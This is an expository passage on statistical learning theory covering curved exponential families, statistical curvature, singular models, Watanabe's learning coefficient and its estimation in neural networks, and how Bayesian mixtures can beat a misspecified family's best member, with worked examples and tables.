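The larger family is an exponential family with sufficient statistics x and x². Its natural parameters, which multiply these statistics in the exponent, are mean/variance and −1/(2 × variance). Amari (1982), in *Differential Geometry of Curved Exponential Families*, shows that this pair traces a parabola as u varies. If the variance were fixed at 1, the pair would be (u, −½) and would trace a straight line. A smooth family inside a larger exponential family is called a curved exponential family if its natural parameters do not form a line or plane.

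Efron (1975), in *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem*, described one-parameter exponential families as straight lines through the space of all distributions, and introduced statistical curvature to measure how far a family is from being exponential. The ordinary curvature of a curve at a point is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. Statistical curvature is the same quantity for the curve of natural parameters, with lengths measured by how easily we can use data to distinguish neighbouring members of the family.

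An equivalent definition does not need the larger family. When the data come from the member θ, the second derivative of log p(x|θ) varies with x, and a linear function of the score accounts for part of this variation. The statistical curvature γ is the standard deviation of the rest, divided by the Fisher information, which is the variance of the score under the same member. *Efron's curvature of the structural gradient model* (Sei, 2018) gives the version for several parameters. The curvature does not depend on the parametrization, and it is zero everywhere only for an exponential family.

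For the instrument, the definition gives γ² = 2a⁴/(1 + 2a²)³. This is about 0.0002 with a 10 per cent error and never exceeds 2/27, or about 0.074, so the family is nearly straight. By comparison, the Cauchy densities with unknown centre have γ² = 2.5.

### A formula for J

Write the density of a curved family as

p(x|θ) = h(x) exp[η(θ) · F(x) − ψ(η(θ))],

where F(x) and ψ belong to the larger family, as before, and η(θ) is the list of natural parameters. (This η is unrelated to the learning rate.) Take θ to be a single number for now, and let m(θ) be the expected value of F(x) under the member θ. The score is

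η′ · (F(x) − m(θ)).

Differentiating again gives

η″ · (F(x) − m(θ)) − η′ · m′(θ).

In an exponential family, m′ equals Vη′, where V is the covariance matrix of F(x) under the member. The last term is therefore η′ᵀVη′, the variance of the score under the member, which is the Fisher information. Call its value at the closest member K. J is minus the expected second derivative under q, so

J = K − η″ · misfit, where misfit = E_q[F(x)] − m(θ*).

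The misfit is the part of the expected sufficient statistics that the closest member fails to match. Efron proves the same formula in *Exponential Families in Theory and Practice*, with the sample average of F(x) in place of its expected value under q. This gives the observed information, the second derivative of the average log loss on the sample, which converges to J as n grows.

The score at θ* averages to zero under q, so η′ · misfit = 0. Only the part of η″ that is not parallel to η′ can therefore contribute. If the family is straight there is no such part, and J = K however badly the family fits. In general

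J = K(1 − γδ),

where δ is the size of the misfit in the direction in which the curve bends, in standard deviations of a single observation. A misfit towards the inside of the bend lowers J, and a misfit towards the outside raises it.

### Two reasons for I and J to differ

The score matrix I is η′ᵀV_qη′, where V_q is the covariance of F(x) under q. Subtracting J gives

I − J = η′ᵀ(V_q − V)η′ + η″ · misfit.

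The first term is the effect of a wrong noise level. It accounts for the whole difference when normals of variance 1 are fitted to data of variance 3. The second term is the curvature multiplied by the misfit.

The two terms can cancel. Efron's notes give an example with seven Poisson counts, 1, 1, 6, 11, 7, 14 and 15, at x = −3, −2, …, 3. The family requires the seven means to lie on a straight line in x. The natural parameter of a Poisson density is the logarithm of its mean, so this family is curved. The best-fitting line is 7.86 + 2.38x.

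Now suppose the seven counts are the true means of seven independent Poisson variables, and each observation is a new set of seven counts. The closest member is the same line, and the floor is 2.25 nats per set. For the slope, K is 14.98, and curvature times misfit raises J to 18.98. I is also 18.98, because a Poisson variance equals its mean, so replacing the fitted means with the true ones changes the noise too. The other entries of J and I also match. The plug-in and Bayes predictions therefore both have an excess of about 1/n, as they would if the true means lay on a line.

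Aboussalah (2026), in *The Curved Exponential Family of Cylindrical Distributions*, works out a similar case for data that pair a list of numbers with a direction, such as a buoy's record of wave height and wave direction. Given the direction, the numbers are normally distributed with a mean that is a linear function of it. The directions follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a circle or sphere. The fit matches the average direction but generally not the second moments of the directions, and the misfit depends only on that gap. The curvature lies only in the regression coefficients. Their observed information uses the actual covariance of the directions, while their expected information uses the covariance implied by the fitted model.

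On the buoy records, the von Mises–Fisher assumption alone adds about 0.45 nats of loss per observation. This misfit changes J for the coefficients, but it changes I by the same amount if the regression part of the model is right.

### What curvature costs when the family contains q

If q is a member of the family, the misfit is zero and V_q equals V, so I = J = K however curved the family is. The Bayes and plug-in predictions then both have the usual excess loss of d/(2n) to leading order, and curvature affects only terms of order 1/n².

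Those terms have a simple interpretation in one-parameter families. If the family is curved, the maximum-likelihood estimate loses some of the sample's information about θ. Liu and Ihler (2014), in *Distributed Estimation, Information Loss and Exponential Families*, explain Efron's result that replacing a large sample with this estimate loses the information of about γ² observations. Amari extends the result to several parameters and shows that no other first-order efficient estimate loses less.

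The loss does not grow with n. In a genetic example in Efron's notes, with 197 animals and one unknown parameter, the loss is about 0.8 of an animal. Aboussalah's losses are larger when the directions cluster tightly. On a circle, the loss for the coefficient along the mean direction approaches nine observations. A loss of nine observations matters in a sample of 30 but is negligible in a sample of 10,000.

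### Means on a circle

A model that R. A. Fisher introduced shows what changes when q lies off the curve. Each observation is a point in the plane, normal with variance 1 in every direction, and the family contains the normals whose mean lies on the unit circle. The natural parameters are the two coordinates of the mean, so the statistical curvature is the ordinary curvature of the circle, which is 1. Let θ be the distance along the circle from the point (1, 0).

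Fisher put the true mean on the circle. Suppose instead that q is normal with variance 1 and mean (b, 0), at a distance b from the centre. The divergence of a member is half the squared distance between the two means:

D(q || p(x|θ)) = (1 − b)²/2 + b(1 − cos θ).

If b is positive, the closest member is θ* = 0, the floor is (1 − b)²/2, and the second derivative there is J = b. The formula for J gives the same value, since K is 1 and the vectors η″ and the misfit both point from (1, 0) towards the centre, with lengths 1 and 1 − b, so J = 1 − (1 − b) = b. The score at θ* is the second coordinate of the observation, which has variance 1, so I = 1.

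The general 1/n formulas then give 1/(2bn) for the plug-in excess, (1 + 1/b)/(2n) for the Gibbs excess and 1/(2n) for the Bayes excess.

| Distance b of the true mean from the centre | Floor (nats) | J | Plug-in excess × n | Gibbs excess × n | Bayes excess × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (on the circle) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

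The height of the floor does not predict how fast the learning curve approaches it. The floor is higher with b = 2 than with b = 0.25, but the plug-in excess is one eighth as large.

The maximum-likelihood member is the point of the circle in the same direction from the centre as the sample mean. With 100 observations, the sample mean typically lies about 0.1 to one side of the line from the centre through the true mean. If the true mean is at distance b = 2 from the centre, this turns the direction by about 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees. If b = 0.25, it turns the direction by about 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees. When b is small, many members are almost equally close to the truth, so it is hard to tell from the data which is closest. The loss also rises more slowly away from θ*, in proportion to b, but the squared error of the angle grows as 1/b², so the plug-in excess is larger for small b.

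As b falls, the posterior widens more slowly than the sampling spread of its centre. With a uniform prior on the circle, the posterior's standard deviation is about 1/√(bn), while the standard deviation of its centre is 1/(b√n). For b = 0.25 the posterior is half as wide as it should be, and a 95 per cent credible interval contains θ* in about 67 per cent of large samples. For b = 2 the interval contains θ* in about 99.4 per cent.

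The Bayes prediction is a mixture of normals whose means lie along an arc, so the mean of the mixture is slightly inside the circle, by half the posterior variance, or 1/(2bn). If the truth is also inside, this shift moves the prediction closer to it and reduces the loss relative to the plug-in prediction by (1 − b)/(2bn) nats, or 1.5/n for b = 0.25. If the truth is outside, the shift moves the prediction away from it, and for b = 2 the Bayes prediction has a loss 0.25/n higher than the plug-in prediction.

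These formulas hold only when b√n is well above 1, so that the sample mean is clearly on one side of the centre. For b = 0.25 and n = 1,000, the exact excesses are 0.0020 for the plug-in prediction, 0.0025 for Gibbs and 0.0005 for Bayes, matching the formulas. At n = 100 the plug-in excess is 0.024, against a predicted 0.020. At n = 10 it is 0.135, below the predicted 0.2, because even a point chosen at random on the circle has an average excess of only 0.25.

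The Pythagorean identity for exponential families also fails on the circle. A member's divergence from the closest member is 1 − cos θ, but its excess loss is b times that. Aboussalah derives the corresponding correction for the cylindrical family, an exact extra term that depends on the misfit and on the difference between the two sets of regression coefficients. The term is zero when the coefficients are equal.

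### The region of stability

If the sample mean falls on the far side of the centre, the fitted point lies in the half of the circle opposite θ*. For b = 0.25 this happens in about 16 per cent of samples of 16 observations and 0.6 per cent of samples of 100.

Efron (2018), in *Curvature and inference for maximum likelihood estimates*, studies this kind of failure in families with several parameters. Each member of the family has a set of values of the average sufficient statistics for which the slope of the likelihood is zero at that member. On the circle, these are the sample means on the straight line through the member and the centre. If the sample mean is on the member's side of the centre, the member maximises the likelihood. If it is beyond the centre, the member is the worst fit on the circle. Efron calls the part of the set where the member is a local maximum the region of stability.

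In a one-parameter family, the boundary is one radius of curvature, 1/γ, from the member, measured in standard deviations of one observation. The observed information falls steadily towards the boundary, where it is zero. On the circle, the observed information is the length of the sample mean, R. When the truth is on the circle, R varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and Fisher argued that the accuracy of the estimate should be judged by the observed R and not by its average. When the truth is off the circle, at distance b from its centre, R tends to b as the sample grows, so the discrepancy between observed and expected information is permanent.

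With several parameters, the region of stability is a convex set, and the observed information matrix is positive definite exactly when the data lie inside it. In the Poisson example, the boundary is 2.85 standard deviations from the fitted means. The same geometry applies to q if its expected sufficient statistics replace the sample averages. Since θ* minimizes the divergence, q cannot lie outside the region of stability of θ*, but it can lie on the boundary, where J is zero in at least one direction.

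### When J is zero

On the circle, J is zero only if the true mean is at the centre, and then every member is equally close. On other curves, J can be zero at a unique closest member. Suppose the means lie on an ellipse with semi-axes of length 2 and 1. Liu and Ihler's formula for this family gives a radius of curvature of ½ at the ends of the long axis and 4 at the ends of the short axis.

When the true mean is half a unit inside the end of either axis, the floor is 0.125 nats. Inside the end of the short axis, J is 0.875 and the plug-in excess is about 0.57/n. Inside the end of the long axis, the true mean is exactly at the centre of curvature, so J is zero and the formula 1/(2Jn) has no finite value.

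Watanabe's 2010 paper computes the learning curve for a case of this kind. The data are again normal in the plane with variance 1 in every direction, now with true mean at the origin, and the members have means

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)),

where a is the parameter. The squared distance of such a mean from the origin is a² + a⁴ − a² + 1 = 1 + a⁴. The divergence is therefore ½ + a⁴/2, the floor is ½, and the closest member is a = 0. Near that member the curve follows the unit circle so closely that the distance from the origin changes only with the fourth power of a, and the second derivative is zero.

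The score at a = 0 is the first coordinate of the observation, which still has variance 1. Let ξ be √n times the average of the first coordinates, a standard normal variable. Close to a = 0, the log-likelihood of member a relative to the closest member is approximately

√n aξ − na⁴/2.

The random term grows in proportion to a, while the expected penalty is tiny until a is fairly large. Setting the derivative to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate,

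â ≈ (ξ / (2√n))^(1/3).

It approaches zero only as n^(−1/6). Its median distance from zero is about 0.22 at n = 1,000 and 0.07 at n = 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about three. In a regular family the factor would be about 32.

The excess loss of the plug-in prediction is half the expected value of â⁴. Writing Q n^(−2/3) for that expected value,

Q = 2^(−4/3) × E[|ξ|^(4/3)] = 2^(−4/3) × 0.831 ≈ 0.330,

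so the excess is about 0.165 n^(−2/3). The value of Q printed in Watanabe's paper is 0.831, which omits the factor 2^(−4/3) that comes from the 2 in the equation for â.

The posterior is approximately normal around â with variance 1/(6nâ²), which is of order n^(−2/3). Drawing a member at random instead of using â adds only a term of order 1/n, so the Gibbs excess is also about 0.165 n^(−2/3). Averaging the densities saves half the posterior variance of log p(x|a). Here the saving is half the expected value of 1/(6nâ²), which is Q n^(−2/3), so

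Bayes excess ≈ (½ − 1) Q n^(−2/3) ≈ −0.165 n^(−2/3).

The loss of the Bayes prediction approaches the plateau from below. As on the circle, averaging moves the mean of the prediction inwards, towards the truth. With J near zero, spreading the posterior along the curve adds almost no loss.

The marginal likelihood gives the same answer. At â the log-likelihood exceeds that of the closest member by 3nâ⁴/2, whose expected value is (3/2)Q n^(1/3). To leading order, the expected total loss is therefore

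E[F(n)] ≈ nL* − (3/2)Q n^(1/3),

and its one-step increase is L* − (Q/2) n^(−2/3). The width of the posterior contributes a further (1/3) ln n to the total, which adds 1/(3n) to the curve. At n = 1,000 the Bayes prediction is then about 0.0013 nats below the plateau. With a learning rate of η, Watanabe's formula for the leading term is (½ − 1/η) Q n^(−2/3), so the Bayes prediction approaches the plateau from above if η is greater than 2.

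The posterior still concentrates on a = 0 in this example, but its width shrinks faster than the distance between its centre and zero. At n = 1,000, when â is at its median distance of 0.22 from zero, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.06, so zero is almost four standard deviations away. The probability that a 95 per cent credible interval contains the closest member therefore tends to zero as n grows.

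Watanabe also states a condition that rules out such slow rates. It holds whenever the closest member is unique and J is positive definite there. The slow rate requires q to be exactly at the centre of curvature, but the learning curve can look the same at moderate n when q is only close to it. If the true mean is moved from the origin to (0, 0.01), J is 0.01 and the plug-in excess is eventually 50/n, which is smaller than 0.165 n^(−2/3) only when n is above about 28 million.

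## Families with redundant parameters, including neural networks

In the ellipse example, J was zero at the closest member only when the true mean lay at one particular point. In mixtures and neural networks, J often has zero eigenvalues because many parameter values describe the same density. The excess loss of the Bayes prediction usually still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the constant is no longer d/2.

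### Many parameters, one density

Suppose each density in the family is a mixture of two normal densities with variance 1, one with mean 0 and weight 1 − a and the other with mean b and weight a, where a and b are the parameters. If the true density q is the standard normal, the best parameters have a = 0 or b = 0. When a = 0, the second component has no weight, so b can have any value. When b = 0, the two components are identical, so a can have any value. The best parameters therefore form two crossing lines instead of a single point.

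A small neural network behaves the same way. Suppose its output is a tanh(bx), where x is the input, and the observed outcomes are pure noise around zero. The best output is zero everywhere, which again requires a = 0 or b = 0.

The loss is constant along each line, so its second derivative in that direction is zero and J has a zero eigenvalue. Where the lines cross, J is zero. The normal approximation to the posterior has covariance J⁻¹/n, and here J⁻¹ does not exist.

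Some redundancy is harmless. In a mixture of two normals with free means, exchanging the components leaves the density unchanged, so the best parameter is never unique. Watanabe points out that if this is the only redundancy and J is positive definite at both best parameters, the posterior has the same shape around each. One can then apply the regular theory to the posterior around either one. Redundancy usually causes trouble when the family is larger than q requires. A family that is too simple for q is misspecified and typically regular, though it can be singular.

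### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters whose expected log loss is within ε of the plateau L*. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular family, the parameters within ε of the plateau fill an ellipsoid whose width in each of d directions is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ in terms of information. When m = 1, it takes about λ more bits to specify the set of nearly optimal parameters each time ε is halved.

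For an example with a floor, let the family be the normals with variance 1 and mean ab, with a uniform prior on a and b between −1 and 1. Let the data be normal with mean 0 and variance 3. The floor is 0.451 nats, as it was when the mean was a single parameter, and the extra loss of a member is (ab)²/2. This is at most ε when |ab| is at most t = √(2ε), which has prior probability

V(ε) = t (1 − ln t).

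λ is ½ because t is proportional to ε^(1/2), and m is 2 because of the logarithm. A regular family with two parameters has λ = 1. The table compares V(ε) with the corresponding probability for a family whose extra loss is (a² + b²)/2.

| ε (nats) | Extra loss (ab)²/2 | Extra loss (a² + b²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.418 | 0.0157 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0744 | 0.000157 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0107 | 0.00000157 |

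The value of ½ makes sense because the densities depend only on the product ab, so the family contains the same densities as a one-parameter family.

Watanabe's review, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), lists rules that make such calculations quicker. If the extra loss is a sum of terms with separate parameters, their learning coefficients add. If it is a product of such terms, λ is the smallest of their coefficients. For example, a² has λ = ½ and b⁴ has λ = ¼, so a² + b² has λ = 1, a²b² has λ = ½, and a²b⁴ has λ = ¼. Multiplying the loss by a factor bounded above and below by positive constants does not change λ. The losses of the mixture and the tanh network differ from (ab)² only by such a factor, so both models have λ = ½.

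Unlike d, λ depends on q. Lau and colleagues give a regression family with one parameter w between 0 and 1 and the output

w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

If the true function is f₁, the loss is quadratic near w = 1 and λ = ½. If it is f₂, the loss grows as w¹⁶ near w = 0 and λ = 1/16. They point out that a low λ does not mean the function itself is simple, since f₁ could be the identity and f₂ a random lookup table.

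λ also depends on the prior. If the prior density is positive at the best parameters, λ is at most d/2. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, is zero at singular points. According to Watanabe's review, it makes λ at least d/2, which removes the advantage of a smaller λ.

### The law for the excess loss

Under a condition discussed below, Watanabe proved in the 2010 paper that the learning curves for standard Bayes (η = 1) are

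Bayes loss ≈ L* + λ/n,

Gibbs loss ≈ L* + (λ + ν)/n.

L* includes the floor, so the law describes how the loss approaches its plateau whether or not the family contains q. The singular fluctuation ν is half the limiting expected value of the functional variance V from the estimate of the Bayes loss. It measures how much the members that the posterior still favours disagree about the data. In a regular family, λ = d/2 and ν = tr(IJ⁻¹)/2, which recovers the earlier formulas. For a general learning rate η, the Bayes excess is [(λ − ν)/η + ν]/n, so ν cancels only at η = 1.

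In the example with mean ab, ν is 3/2, half the variance of the data. The Gibbs excess is therefore about 2/n and the Bayes excess about 0.5/n, as for the one-parameter normals. But the multiplicity m slows the convergence to these values, because it adds the term −(m − 1) ln ln n to the expected total loss, which subtracts about 1/(n ln n) from the learning curve. By direct calculation, the Bayes excess is about half of λ/n at n = 100 and about 85 per cent of it at n = 1,000,000.

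The law also holds up at practical sample sizes in larger families. In *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (2007) simulated linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and H hidden units, trained on 500 observations. The true linear map had rank three, so three hidden units were enough to represent it. The simulated column gives the average divergence of the Bayes prediction from q.

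| Hidden units H | Parameters d | d/(2n) | λ/n | Simulated excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.036 | 0.0270 | 0.0284 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.0300 | 0.0308 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.060 | 0.0320 | 0.0330 |
| 6 | 72 | 0.072 | 0.0340 | 0.0350 |

The simulated values are 3 to 5 per cent above λ/n and well below d/(2n). Doubling the hidden units from three to six raises the excess by less than a quarter. With one or two hidden units, the network cannot represent the true map. The average divergence is 6.2 nats with one unit and 3.0 nats with two, and the floor accounts for almost all of it.

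Maximum likelihood does not benefit in the same way. When the best parameters form a continuum, it can pick whichever one leads to the best fit to the noise, whereas a Bayesian learner averages over them. Watanabe's review gives the excess for maximum likelihood, in many singular families, as 1/(2n) times the expected largest value of a squared random fluctuation over all the best parameters.

### Why the law holds

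The earlier marginal likelihood argument still applies. After n observations, substantial posterior weight remains only on parameters whose extra loss is about 1/n or less. Their prior probability, V(1/n), is about n^(−λ), up to logarithmic factors, instead of n^(−d/2). The term (d/2) ln n in E[F(n)] therefore becomes λ ln n, and the excess loss becomes λ/n.

A rigorous proof requires computing the volume near points where the set of best parameters crosses itself or forms a cusp. The proof uses Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities. For any analytic loss, meaning one that equals its power series near each point, the theorem gives new coordinates in which the extra loss is a single product of even powers.

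In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) works this out for a small neural network whose extra loss is

(ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

A loss of this form, up to constant factors, arises when the output is a(bx + b²x²) + cx, the inputs are symmetric around zero and the true output is zero. The two terms vanish together on a complicated set. Now replace c by a new coordinate s, defined by c = ab(bs − 1). Then ab + c = ab²s, and the loss becomes

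a²b⁴ (1 + s²).

The change of coordinates multiplies volumes by |a|b². Each coordinate then gives its own exponent. In the b direction, the loss is at most ε when |b| is at most about ε^(1/4), and integrating b² up to that point gives a volume proportional to ε^(3/4). In the a direction, the same calculation gives a volume proportional to ε. The term with the smaller exponent dominates as ε goes to zero. Three other sets of coordinates cover the remaining parameters, and none gives a smaller exponent. So λ = ¾, which is half of d/2 = 3/2 for these three parameters.

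The new coordinates also simplify the random part of the likelihood. Let r² be the extra loss of a member, where r is a product of powers of the new coordinates. Over n observations, the log-likelihood of the closest member exceeds that of this member by

nr² − √n r ξ,

where ξ is a random term that approaches a normal variable with bounded variance. In a regular family, the log-likelihood has the same quadratic form in the distance from θ*. The product r now takes the place of that distance, and λ takes the place of d/2 in the volume. Integrating over the posterior then gives λ and ν as the only two constants in the learning curves.

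### The condition when the family does not contain q

The term ξ has bounded variance only if the log-likelihood ratio of each observation shrinks at least as fast as r near the best parameters. In the 2010 paper, Watanabe ensures this with the renormalizable condition. There must be a constant A > 0 such that, for all members near the closest one,

L(θ) − L* ≥ A × D(p* || p(x|θ)).

Any member that predicts almost as well as p* must be almost the same density as p*. Later papers usually state this requirement as relatively finite variance, which means that the expected square of ln(p*/p) under q is at most a constant times the expected value of ln(p*/p) under q.

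The condition limits how often a member beats p* by luck. Over n observations, the expected lead of p* is n times the member's extra loss. If the variance of the log ratio is at most a constant c times the extra loss, the standard deviation of the lead is at most √(cn × extra loss), so luck rarely makes up the difference once n times the extra loss is large. Without the condition, a member can have a tiny extra loss but make quite different predictions from p*, and the chance fluctuations in the lead then stay large relative to its expected value.

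The condition holds automatically in a well-specified family, because p* = q and the two sides are equal with A = 1. It also holds automatically in a regular family. There the extra loss grows at least as fast as a positive multiple of the squared distance from θ*, because J is positive definite, and the divergence from p* grows no faster than another multiple of that squared distance. In regression with normal noise of fixed variance, the condition holds with A = 1 if the family contains the true regression function and only the noise is wrong, as in the example with mean ab.

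If the family is singular and the regression function is wrong, the condition may hold or fail. An example is a linear network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden unit. The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true outputs are s x₁ and x₂, with s at least 1, plus normal noise with variance 1, as the network assumes. One hidden unit can transmit only one combination of the inputs. For s above 1, the closest member of the family predicts s x₁ and 0, which leaves a floor of ½ nat. The network has four parameters, but doubling the weights into the hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves the predictions unchanged. Only three directions in parameter space change the predictions, so λ = 3/2 instead of 2.

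Now move the network slightly away from the closest member, so that it predicts s x₁ + t x₂ and t x₁ + (t²/s) x₂. For small t,

extra loss ≈ (1 − 1/s) t², and divergence from p* ≈ t².

The ratio 1 − 1/s is also the smallest over all directions, so the condition holds near p* for any A below 1 − 1/s. At s = 2 the ratio is ½, and the excess of the Bayes prediction approaches 1.5/n. At s = 1.01 the ratio is about 0.01, and the 1.5/n approximation becomes accurate only with much more data. At s = 1 the two inputs matter equally, and the network does equally well by transmitting x₁, x₂ or any mixture of them with the same weights in and out. Infinitely many densities then tie for closest to the true density, so the condition fails.

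Ties between different densities always violate the variance form of the condition, as Troiani and Murfet (2026) note in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. Two tied members have the same expected loss, so their expected log ratio is zero. The condition would then require the expected square of the log ratio to be zero too, which is impossible if the densities differ. The condition can also fail when the closest member is unique, as in the example where the excess shrank as n^(−2/3).

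### Estimating λ in trained networks

Exact values of λ are known for few networks. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends earlier results for deep linear networks to three-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on λ that holds for any analytic activation function. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling.

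Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient by restricting the volume V(ε) to a neighbourhood of one trained parameter θ̂. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nη × [average training loss over the local posterior − training loss at θ̂], with η = 1/ln n.

The formula works because n times the extra loss averages about λ/η under a posterior with a small learning rate η. In a regular family, each of the d parameters contributes 1/(2η) to this average, so multiplying by η gives d/2. For a network trained on 50,000 examples, 1/η is about 10.8. If the average loss over the neighbourhood is 0.1 nats above the loss at θ̂, the estimate of λ is 50,000 × 0.1/10.8, or about 460, which could be a tiny fraction of the number of parameters.

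A normal prior centred at θ̂ keeps the posterior local. The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small random batches of data and adds random noise to each step. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values, even when θ̂ came from ordinary training. When they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, a higher learning rate (the optimiser's step size, not η), smaller batches and higher momentum each led to a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy.

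Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested the sampling step harder by comparing SGLD with four other samplers on deep linear networks of about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. These tests used the most degenerate of the best parameters, where λ is smallest. A second set used more typical best parameters, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because finding the exact λ at these points takes too much computation in larger networks.

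Each of the five samplers had an average error near zero at some step size, but a large share of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two samplers that rescale the steps for each parameter, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks by λ more reliably, which matters when researchers only want to know whether λ rose or fell during training. None of the five was accurate everywhere. SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate parameters but was accurate at typical ones, where the two rescaled samplers overestimated it.

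Hitchcock and Hoogland then applied the samplers to single attention heads in a four-layer language model trained on a large text collection. No exact λ is available for these heads, so they could check only whether the estimates were stable. Unlike SGLD, the RMSProp version gave consistent curves over training. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

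Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated λ for each attention head of a two-layer language model to follow how the heads specialised during training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of the neighbourhood more directly. Its method needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data to settle.

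### What these estimates assume

The local theory relies on relatively finite variance. The deep linear tests, the only ones here with exact values to compare against, satisfy this condition because the researchers generated the data from a network in the family. They therefore provide little evidence about accuracy under misspecification. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. If it fails, λ̂ may still describe the shape of the loss around θ̂, but λ̂/n need not equal the excess over the plateau.

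The theory also does not fully justify the sampling used to estimate λ. Standard convergence theorems for SGLD require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the theorems do not apply to networks with two or more layers. The normal prior covers the whole parameter space, while the theory assumes a bounded neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this does not change λ under suitable conditions.

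The λ/n law describes predictions averaged over a posterior, but most networks predict from one set of trained weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows the usual approach of treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate Bayesian model, so λ̂ is well defined at that point without assuming that training samples from the posterior. Lau and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favours regions with low λ, but the proofs cover only Bayesian learning. Their ResNet18 results, which show an association between λ̂ and test accuracy, are consistent with that suspicion but do not establish that a single trained network has an excess loss of λ/n.

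## Why averaging over members can beat the best member

Both d/(2n) and λ/n describe a Bayes prediction whose loss approaches the plateau from above. In the ellipse example, the loss approached it from below. This is possible because the floor limits single members, while the Bayes prediction is a weighted average of members, which can be closer to q than any of them.

### The floor for mixtures

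The convex hull of a family is the set of all weighted averages of its members. Whatever the data and the prior, the Bayes prediction belongs to the hull, so its divergence from q is at least

hull floor = smallest D(q || p) over all p in the convex hull.

A single member is a mixture with all its weight on that member, so the hull floor is never above the ordinary floor. The two can be equal, or the hull floor can be lower, even zero.

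| Family | Data | Floor (nats) | Hull floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins from 0.7 to 0.9 | Coin 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Two coins, 1/4 and 3/4 | Fair coin | 0.144 | 0 |
| Urns with at most half the balls of one colour | 4 white, 1 red, 1 blue | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| Normals with variance 1 | Normal, variance 3 | 0.451 | 0 |
| Normals with variance 1 | Normal, variance 1/3 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

The urn comes from *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021). It holds four white balls, one red and one blue, but the learner wrongly rules out every urn in which one colour makes up more than half. Two of the remaining urns tie for closest to the true one. One has three white balls, two blue and one red, and the other has blue and red exchanged. Their equal mixture correctly makes red and blue equally likely, which neither urn does alone. It still gives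 white a probability of one half instead of two thirds, so a positive floor remains.

The last two rows differ because averaging normals over their means can only widen them. A normal with variance 3 is an average of normals with variance 1 whose means are normally distributed with variance 2. No average of normals with variance 1 has a variance below 1.

We can test whether averaging could help by computing the expected value of p/p* under q for each member p, without searching the whole hull. If this expectation is at most 1 for every member, as it always is in a convex family, it is also at most 1 for every mixture. The expected logarithm of mixture/p* is then at most ln 1 = 0, so no mixture beats p*. If the expectation exceeds 1 for some member, moving a little weight from p* to that member lowers the loss. For the variance-1 normals and a member whose mean is off by 1, the expected ratio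 is 2.72 when the data have variance 3 and 0.72 when they have variance 1/3.

### A fair coin and two biased candidates

A learner predicts tosses of a fair coin but considers only two head probabilities, 1/4 and 3/4, with equal prior weight. Before the first toss, it forecasts their average, 0.5, which is correct and has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. Each candidate alone has an expected loss of 0.837 nats, the plateau of the learning curve.

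One toss makes the forecast worse. After a head, the candidate 3/4 has posterior weight 3/4, so the forecast is 0.625 and the expected loss is 0.725. After a tail, the forecast is 0.375 and the expected loss is the same. The two candidates are equally good, but Bayes' rule shifts weight toward one of them after every toss.

Let k be the number of heads minus the number of tails. The posterior odds of 3/4 against 1/4 are 3^k, so the forecast depends only on k, and k is a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability. The total loss of the candidate that is ahead after n tosses is

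0.837n − (ln 3 / 2) |k|.

The learner's own total loss, minus the log marginal likelihood, exceeds this by at most ln 2. The expected value of |k| is close to √(2n/π), or 0.798√n, so

E[F(n)] ≈ 0.837n − 0.438√n + ln 2.

The one-step increase of this total gives the learning curve:

expected loss after n tosses ≈ 0.837 − 0.219/√n.

| Tosses, n | Expected loss (nats) | Approximation | Samples in which one candidate has over 99% |
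|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | – | 0% |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.618 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.776 | 0.768 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 96% |

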